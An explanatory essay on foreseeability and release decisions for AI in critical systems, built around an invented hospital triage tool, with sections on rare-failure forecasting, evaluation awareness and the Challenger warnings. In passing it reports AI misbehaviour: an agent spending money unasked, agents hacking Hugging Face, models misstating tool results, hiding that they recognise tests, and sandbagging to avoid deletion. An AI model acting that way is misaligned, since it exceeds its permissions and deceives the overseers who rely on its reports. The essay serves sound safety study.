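# Were the risks of AI in critical systems knowable in advance, and when should a known hazard delay release?

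## What it means for a risk to be known, knowable or foreseeable

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort patients in hospitals, drive vehicles, run government services and guard computer networks. Some of these systems have failed and hurt people, and investigators, courts and journalists then ask whether anyone could have known. Engineers in spaceflight, aviation, medicine and nuclear power have faced that question for decades. They have also faced the harder question, before any harm occurs, of how much a danger that a company knows about should count against the planned release date. People answer both questions with the words "known", "knowable" and "foreseeable", but often mean different things by them.

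A hospital plans to switch on an AI triage tool in its emergency department on Monday morning. The tool sorts patients by urgency as they arrive, so that the most urgent go first. A software company built it on top of a language model from a larger AI firm, and the hospital is the software company's first customer. On Friday afternoon, a tester at the software company runs one more batch of cases. The batch includes forty fictional patients who are having a heart attack without chest pain, and the tool sends six of them to the queue for people who can safely wait. The tester writes an email about the fault. By then the hospital has trained its nurses on the tool and built Monday's rota around it, and the medical director has to decide whether to go ahead.

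The fault is a hazard: a feature of a system, or of the way people use it, that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, uses the same two parts. Suppose the department sees two such patients a week. At the tester's rate of 15%, the tool would misplace one about every three weeks. With only forty cases, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 7% to 29%, or from one patient every seven weeks to one every twelve days. How many misplaced patients would come to harm depends on the hospital. If a nurse checks everyone in the slow queue within fifteen minutes, the risk is much lower, even though the hazard is unchanged.

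An emergency department is a critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off a service that many depend on. *Annex III* of the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, along with safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. On Friday the tester did an internal evaluation, which is a developer's own testing of a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The release would be on Monday, when the tool would become available to users outside the company that made it.

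The invented fault is realistic. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models from 2025 the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital and compared the answers with the emergency doctors' decisions. GPT-5 in its quick "Instant" mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted. Qwen 3, a Chinese model, identified about 79% of them, but would also have admitted about 43% of the people whom the doctors sent home. Nobody followed the patients afterwards, so these figures measure disagreement with doctors rather than harm. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of triage tools for general practice, the share of cases that a tool rated as milder than they were ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and no study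 reported a serious injury attributable to the tool. Even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, so the director cannot assume that waiting is free of risk.

### Four levels of knowledge

If a patient is harmed, what people say about it will depend on who knew about the fault and who could have known.

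| Level of knowledge | In the hospital's case | Where blame falls | What could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowable: nobody could have known | No test that anyone had thought of would have shown the fault | On nobody for the fault itself, though perhaps on someone for having no fallback | Safety margins, human checks, fast learning from the first failure |
| Knowable: reasonable testing would have shown it | The company never tried heart attacks without chest pain | On whoever should have tested | Better tests, and time to run them |
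| Known to someone in the organisation | The tester's email gets no further than a project manager | On the organisation more than on the tester | A route by which warnings reach the person who decides |
| Known to the person who decided | The director reads the email and switches the tool on | On the director, if the reasons were poor | Rules on who may accept a hazard, and on what grounds |

A hazard that the director knows about was also knowable, so a case belongs at the highest level that the evidence supports.

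The British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s, found unheeded warnings before all of them, and called such accidents failures of foresight. On that view, almost no accidents are unknowable. Downer (2010) disagrees in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, and his main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off this Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Engineers already knew that the skins of some early 737s cracked. They also believed, with good reason, that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and that any rupture would stop at the straps around a ten-inch panel and let the air out harmlessly. Both beliefs proved wrong on that flight. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that results from a belief that was wrong even though it was logical and well supported.

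Downer expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative technology, and to recur until engineers revise the belief behind them. If he is right, AI should produce some of them. Companies could also misuse the label, since any company would like its accidents to be classified this way. Even in the Aloha case, the official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance programme, while the airline answered that the aircraft had met every federal requirement.

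Whether a hazard was knowable depends on what testing it was reasonable to expect. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model as an adviser to people deciding whether to seek care. The model repeatedly failed to turn urgent warning signs into urgent advice, and according to the audit, evaluators could easily miss this if they graded only how plausible and fluent the answers were. A company can therefore test extensively and still miss the hazard. What is reasonable also depends on cost. Nedos and colleagues used publicly available models with default settings, a single fixed prompt and records the hospital already held. A firm that sells triage software could hardly claim that it couldn't afford a test of that sort.

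More testing would not have helped when someone in the organisation already knew of the hazard. Fifteen workers died in an explosion at the Texas City oil refinery in 2005. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) recounts that assessments of the refinery's culture all agreed that managers discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward. In such a place, saying "the company knew" is misleading even when it is true, because the people who set budgets and schedules may not have known what a technician knew.

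If the person who made a decision knew of the danger, that establishes who must answer for the decision, but not whether it was wrong. The director may have read "some cardiac cases come out low" and learned of the hazard but not the size of the risk, because the email left out the six-in-forty figure. Or the director may have had the full figures, compared them with the nurses' own error rate, put an extra nurse on the slow queue and gone ahead with good reason. At this level, simply providing more information no longer works as prevention, because the director already had it.

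### A kind of harm and its exact course

Which of the four levels a case falls under depends on how one describes the harm. Suppose the director goes ahead, and on Wednesday night a 71-year-old woman with nausea and an aching jaw waits three hours and dies of a heart attack. Everyone in the building knew that an AI triage tool would sometimes get a patient wrong. The tester knew that this tool underrated heart attacks without chest pain. Nobody could have known that this woman would arrive on Wednesday, while the only senior nurse was busy with a road accident. All three descriptions fit the same death, and in the argument afterwards each side will choose the one that supports its case.

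A kind of harm can be foreseeable even when its exact course is not. One can predict that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may break rules to finish a task, even without knowing which rule, which task or which day. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Although nobody could have predicted that particular sponsorship, an agent that can make commitments overnight may well make one its owner never wanted. A rule requiring the agent to ask before spending money would have stopped this one without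 anyone having to predict the details.

The same split appeared in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reported that benchmarks and expert assessments had suggested that models were capable of such an attack. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, listed five features of the incident that she had been "very wrong about".

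In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind, so foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the kind. The legal scholar Anat Lior has argued that courts can treat alignment failures, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions, as foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. Yao accepts that this is enough to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but finds it little help in dividing fault between a developer and a user when neither could have foreseen the particular failure.

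A risk can be described too broadly. "AI may cause harm" is true of every system, so it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do. A workable rule is to describe the harm just specifically enough to choose a precaution. "Heart attacks without chest pain may land in the slow queue" is specific enough, because it points to giving an ECG to older patients with nausea or jaw pain. That test would have caught the woman's heart attack on Wednesday without anyone having to foresee her particular case.

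The Aloha flight shows a weakness in the rule. The engineers had predicted the kind of harm, cracks in the skin, and had taken precautions against it. But those precautions assumed slow cracks and small ruptures, and the aircraft failed in a different way. A spending limit or a heart trace works more or less regardless of how the failure unfolds. Knowing the kind of harm is much less reassuring when a precaution works only if the failure unfolds as expected.

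The sociologist Charles Perrow went further, arguing that in a system with millions of interacting parts, some disastrous coincidence of trivial faults is close to inevitable, though no one can say which. He called these disasters normal accidents. In Downer's account of Perrow's argument, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began when a blocked filter leaked moisture that tripped the cooling valves. The backup valves happened to be shut, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then failed while its indicator showed that it had worked. Perrow's prediction is too general to help an operator decide which valve to fix, but it bears on the earlier choice of whether to build or connect such a system at all.

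### Developer and operator

The company and the hospital discussed so far represent a developer and an operator, which know different things. The developer makes the AI system or the model inside it, and the operator installs the system and uses it in its own work. The AI Act calls them the provider and the deployer, and uses "operator" more broadly to cover developers, importers and distributors too.

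Two organisations can sometimes identify a hazard together that neither could identify from its own information. The software company knows how it built the tool, which cases it tested and which it left out. The hospital knows that after midnight one nurse covers the whole waiting room and nobody rechecks the slow queue for hours. The danger to the woman on Wednesday came from both sets of facts together, and the company and the hospital could have worked it out in one phone call.

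The firm behind the underlying language model is a third party in the hospital's case, and it may never have heard of the hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes responsibility as usually spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. It adds that outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a design choice because companies do not publish full information on how they manage risk.

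The EU AI Act requires developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from a system's intended purpose but that ordinary human behaviour may well produce. The European Commission's list of definitions ties the intended purpose to the provider and to what it wrote in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The law firm White & Case argues in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the Act leaves open whose intention counts, but the definition makes this clearer than the objection suggests. Foreseeability is harder to judge in practice. If the manual says "adults only" and a hurried nurse uses the tool on a child, that is misuse, but whether anyone should have foreseen it depends on how nurses behave under pressure, which the hospital knows far more about than the company does.

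### Testing inside the company and release

With most products, danger to the public begins at release. The triage tool, for example, can't hurt the public while it sits on the software company's test machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most powerful AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that these models are an exception. Thieves may steal an unreleased model. Employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it while the company is still training it or using it internally. Stopping internal use ends some of these dangers, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company holds the model.

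Release and internal testing put different people at risk. Release exposes users and the people they serve, such as a hospital's patients, but the operator at least knows that it has installed something new. Internal testing of a powerful model can expose people who are not customers and do not know that a test is under way. Before release, the developer holds almost all the knowledge about the model, and much of it is provisional because the test is meant to find out what the model can do. Outsiders learn only what the company tells them, unless it lets them in. Wiblin (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic did so. As part of METR's effort to assess unreleased models, a tester spent three weeks at the company working out how a hostile model might launch a rogue copy of itself. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development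 or prototyping before they reach the market.

As a step between the test machine and a full release, the medical director could run the tool beside the nurses for a few weeks and ignore its answers. Patients would get the same care as before while staff counted how often the tool assigned a patient having a heart attack to the slow queue. This would test the tool on real patients instead of the tester's forty fictional ones, but it would delay the release.

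## What testing before release can and cannot reveal

The tester found the triage tool's fault by trying it on forty cases of heart attack without chest pain, but somebody had to think of that kind of patient first. Engineers have methods for identifying such cases before anyone runs a test. These methods require no data and take people who know the system only a few days.

### Finding hazards on paper

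Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure that the US military wrote down in 1949, examines a system part by part. A team asks how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. In the classic version, the team then scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. A sheet for the triage tool might look like this, with invented scores.

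| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Rates a heart attack without chest pain as minor | Patient waits for hours | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Symptom form | Cuts off a long description | Model misses a warning sign | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Screen | Shows a result beside the wrong name | Two patients swap places | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
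| Network | Goes down | Nurses sort patients by hand | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

The language model scores highest, largely because nobody in the waiting room would notice its mistake. That result alone would have justified the tester's batch. But multiplying the ratings can mislead. A fatal failure that is very rare and easy to spot could score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, the same as the network going down. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a lookup table that puts severity first.

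FMEA also looks at one part at a time, and some accidents happen while every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to analyze such accidents. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, here a death in the waiting room, and draws a diagram of who controls what. The tool ranks patients, the nurse can overrule the tool, and information about a patient's condition reaches either of them only if somebody checks the patient. For each command in the diagram, the team asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't have, gave it at the wrong moment, or left it in force too long. Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen.

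The tester found that the tool put someone with a heart attack in the slow queue. Leaving a patient in that queue too long is a different hazard. For example, a man arrives at ten in the evening with a mild stomach ache, and the tool correctly ranks him low. By midnight his appendix has burst, but the tool ranked him only once, on arrival, and the one nurse on duty has no time to recheck the queue. A batch of test cases could never expose this hazard, because each case ends with the correct ranking on arrival. A rule that somebody must recheck every waiting patient each half hour would deal with it.

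Neither method produces a failure rate. Both depend on what the participants know, so the software company should invite a night nurse. Unlike a valve, a language model doesn't have a short list of ways to fail, because it may handle one description of a heart attack correctly and miss another. Someone has to run test cases to find out how often that happens.

### How much a run of successes proves

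If a tool fails at random at some unknown rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out failure rates that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n when n is large. This result is called the rule of three.

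After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. This is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out how expected failures grow in proportion to use. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could therefore still fail 30,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

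By the same arithmetic, small tests provide less assurance. Even if the tool had sent all forty of the tester's heart attack cases to the right queue, it could still have been sending one such patient in fourteen to the wrong one. The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are not independent, so they are closer to one trial than to 10,000.

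*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

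That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the fleet's death rate to within 20%, the developer would need about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating it with a reasonable chance of success would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the test that requires 275 million miles for deaths requires only 3.9 million for injuries, or two months of driving. Developers can therefore measure frequent harms on the road long before they can measure deaths. A larger fleet would shorten the wait, but it would still drive those miles on public roads, among people who never agreed to be part of the test.

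Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. A safety researcher objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, because nobody builds a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it is driven. The researcher concluded that strong safety claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after driving without failures depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

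How much confidence a clean test justifies depends heavily on how confident someone was beforehand, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a system is either good, failing once in a million uses, or bad, failing once in a thousand. A good system will almost certainly complete 1,000 trials without failing, and a bad one will do so 37% of the time. After a clean run, someone who was 90% sure the system was good should be 96% sure. Someone who was 10% sure should be 23% sure, and should still oppose release. Analysis on paper matters here too, because it provides much of the justification for confidence before the first trial.

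### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how likely the model is to fail. On a single try, a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries will nearly always look the same as one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method that uses these probabilities. For each test question, they measure p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p, and keep the ten highest scores.

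The forecast rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of all questions that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the theory suggests that the logarithm of this fraction often falls along a nearly straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The score that one question in n will exceed is then

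ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns that score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test questions draws a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A test that asks each question once will very probably produce no dangerous answers. Depending on how steeply that rate rises with the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 questions might draw a dangerous answer once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. The developer would then have good reason to expect dangerous answers in large-scale use, despite having seen none.

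To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small sample of the questions and compared them with the results from a larger sample. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst question were that close. The average error in that wider set was about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

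An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can help distinguish one failure a year from one an hour, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether it will misplace one patient a month or ten. The "deployment" in these experiments was also only a larger batch of the same artificial questions, at most a thousand times the size of the test.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones, that the line stays straight, and that the test includes the kinds of question that will cause the most trouble. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the last two assumptions fail. Using real user messages that a public dataset marked as toxic, they forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst message was too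 low. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was about sixty times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a test can miss a rare kind of message that later appears in use, so a forecast line fitted to the test results describes only the other kinds. If a model's answers to common messages carry little information about its answers to rare ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can do better. They therefore retrained the models to make their worst cases easier to predict, which cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in a password game and a simulated maze. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

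A related method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) produced reliable forecasts, but on an easier problem. The paper used 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and split the resulting 7,725 at random between test and deployment. Almost every original question would therefore have had versions in both sets, so few surprises of the kind that Schwarzer and Niekum describe could arise.

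### Forecasts compared with real use

Unlike those researchers, who checked their forecasts against more test data, a team at OpenAI checked its forecasts against real use after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write its own. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team graded real conversations in the same way. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, show how widely the forecasts varied in quality.

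| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

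The team correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple. It also forecast a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional dependence, but these more than doubled, so anyone relying on the forecast would have been falsely reassured. The forecast was furthest off, by a factor of 21, for the behavior in the last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, over several releases, its median forecast of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. Overall, however, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor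 worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did best where behaviour had changed, which is also where a forecast is most needed for a release decision.

Williams and colleagues improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out, so the forecasts in the table were not strictly made before release. They froze these forecasts before looking at the results. Their original forecasts, filed before the release, showed no statistically reliable advantage over either of the cheaper methods.

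Most of the large errors arose because the simulation's setting differed slightly from the real service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering can probably close much of that gap, but it won't help with very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments were limited to failures that occur in at least about one message in 200,000. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Graders also count only the faults that someone has specified. An automated search for new faults would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 reached users, although this is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. Human testers sometimes notice problems that the scores don't show, as a few did before an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

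Outsiders can run a weaker version of the same test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's private records. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour mostly fell within a factor of eleven of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely reporting that a task is done, than for the rest. Old chats contain little of that work, so public data is least useful for testing the systems that can do the most on their own.

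Agents are hard to simulate even with private data, because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other programs that keep changing. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems would be realistic but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate those systems' responses. When the imitating model had the original files and records of earlier responses, a model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. A month after OpenAI published this work, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

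### Tests that differ from use

Even a careful test can be wrong about how well a model will work at a particular hospital. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are usually judged by the chance that they give a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it, which would be 50% for guessing. Epic's documents reported 76% to 83%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported 63%. At the alert setting examined in the study, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

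Those figures describe a version that Epic has since replaced. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic was adopting a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before use, and making the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can look accurate in old records and still give the doctor little warning. The Michigan team needed only records that the hospital already had, so other hospitals with similar records could have found the weakness before switching the alerts on.

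Language models, unlike the sepsis model, can sometimes react to being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

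Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves, but it gives testers a reason to doubt good behaviour. Testers also can't rely on the model to say that it has recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the US think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic model, tested before its release, often considered that it might be in an evaluation.

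Tests of ability have the same problem in reverse, because a model may hide what it can do. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. At companies where a high score triggers extra safeguards, a model that did this could escape them. Tests built from real conversations reduce the problem, since they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they contain few of the dangerous requests that a developer most wants to try.

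### What the medical director may believe

Suppose the software company fixes the triage tool and retests it on 3,000 fictional patients without an error. By the rule of three, the medical director may conclude that the tool misplaces fewer than about one in 1,000 patients like these. But if only 60 of them had heart attacks without chest pain, the upper limit for that group is one in 20. If the hospital sees two such patients a week, the tool could still misplace one every ten weeks. The director should ask how many cases the test included from each dangerous group, and whether the company had already used the same cases to make the fix. If it had, the tool may have learned little beyond those cases, and the rule of three no longer applies.

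Running the tool beside the nurses for four weeks would test it under real conditions, but on only about eight of these patients. Even if it got all eight right, the upper bound on its error rate for such patients would be 31%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take thirty weeks, which few suppliers would accept. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI developers are also allowing less time between first internal use and release.

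Testing the tool on the hospital's old records would be quicker. Three years of records would contain about 300 heart attacks without chest pain, and the company could run the tool on all of them in an afternoon. If it missed none, the bound would fall to 1%. But nurses wrote those notes for each other and may write differently once a machine reads them, so the director would still want to run the tool alongside the nurses for four weeks to check for that.

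If the tool did well on both the records and the trial, the director could reasonably believe that this version rarely misplaces such patients in this hospital. The results would not justify the same belief about a later version, or about a kind of patient that neither the records nor the trial included. The hospital still needs a nurse to recheck the slow queue for those patients.

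## How warnings get lost inside an organisation

Test results help the medical director only if the director sees them. The tester's email about the triage tool goes first to a project manager, who may shorten, soften or delay it. The Challenger space shuttle disaster left one of the clearest records of how a warning moves through an organisation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned people who had known of the warning, including some who had not passed it on.

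### Damaged seals

Two booster rockets lifted the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them as stacks of steel cases, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw the work. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between the cases kept the burning gas in, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

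Engineers had reason to distrust that joint before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol pumped water into a case at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint should have tightened, but it opened slightly and pressed less firmly on the rings. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

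The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with an O-ring that hot gas had eroded by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", NASA's label for a part that had no backup and could kill the crew if it failed. The programme's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol went on using the old label, which implied that the backup worked.

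Damage to the O-rings became common in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory, so NASA kept flying on a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches because the ring had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know it existed.

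Cold weather made the problem worse. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far, and hot gas blew past the first ring and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring would spring back when the metal moved away from it. In flight, the backup ring had well under a second to seal. In the tests, a ring at 100°F never lost contact, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

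Marshall's 18-page briefing on the cold flight stated that low temperature had made the leak more likely. For the top-level review in February 1985, somebody reduced it to a single chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

The engineers wrote bluntly. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, opened a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, but he told the commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

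In December Thiokol asked NASA to take the seal problem off its tracking list, although it was still unsolved. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who had proposed this in an internal memo, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy later called this an error. As a result, the list no longer prompted anyone to raise the constraint in the reviews for Challenger.

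### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling heard that the temperature at the launch pad would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight and called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah. They telephoned Marshall's managers at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought the engineers were recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" and decided not to tell Aldrich.

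A second call began at 8:45 p.m., with more than thirty people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that a cold ring is hard and slow to move, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone asked him to put a number on the danger, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest at which they had flown.

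George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, had flown 24 times without one, and might now have to wait until April. He later testified that he did not believe the April remark had gone out over the line, because he had met nobody outside the Florida site who had heard it. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about 30 minutes.

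Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again. Both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. They relied on a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst damage to this kind of joint in flight. They also relied on the second ring, a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on three years earlier.

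The testimony that the Rogers Commission took shows what was left of the warning at each stage.

| When | Who heard it | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Marshall's managers | Thiokol advises against launching below 53°F |
| 11:00 p.m. | The same managers | Cold is a concern, the data are inconclusive, and Thiokol recommends launch |
| 11:30 p.m. | Aldrich | The ships that recover the boosters are in rough seas; nothing about the rings |
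| 5:00 a.m. | William Lucas, Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, and the two teams had resolved it |
| 9:00 a.m. | The team managing the launch | Ice on the pad; apparently nothing about the rings |

Reinartz had asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lucas did not tell Aldrich either, because as Marshall's director he was not part of the reporting channel. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

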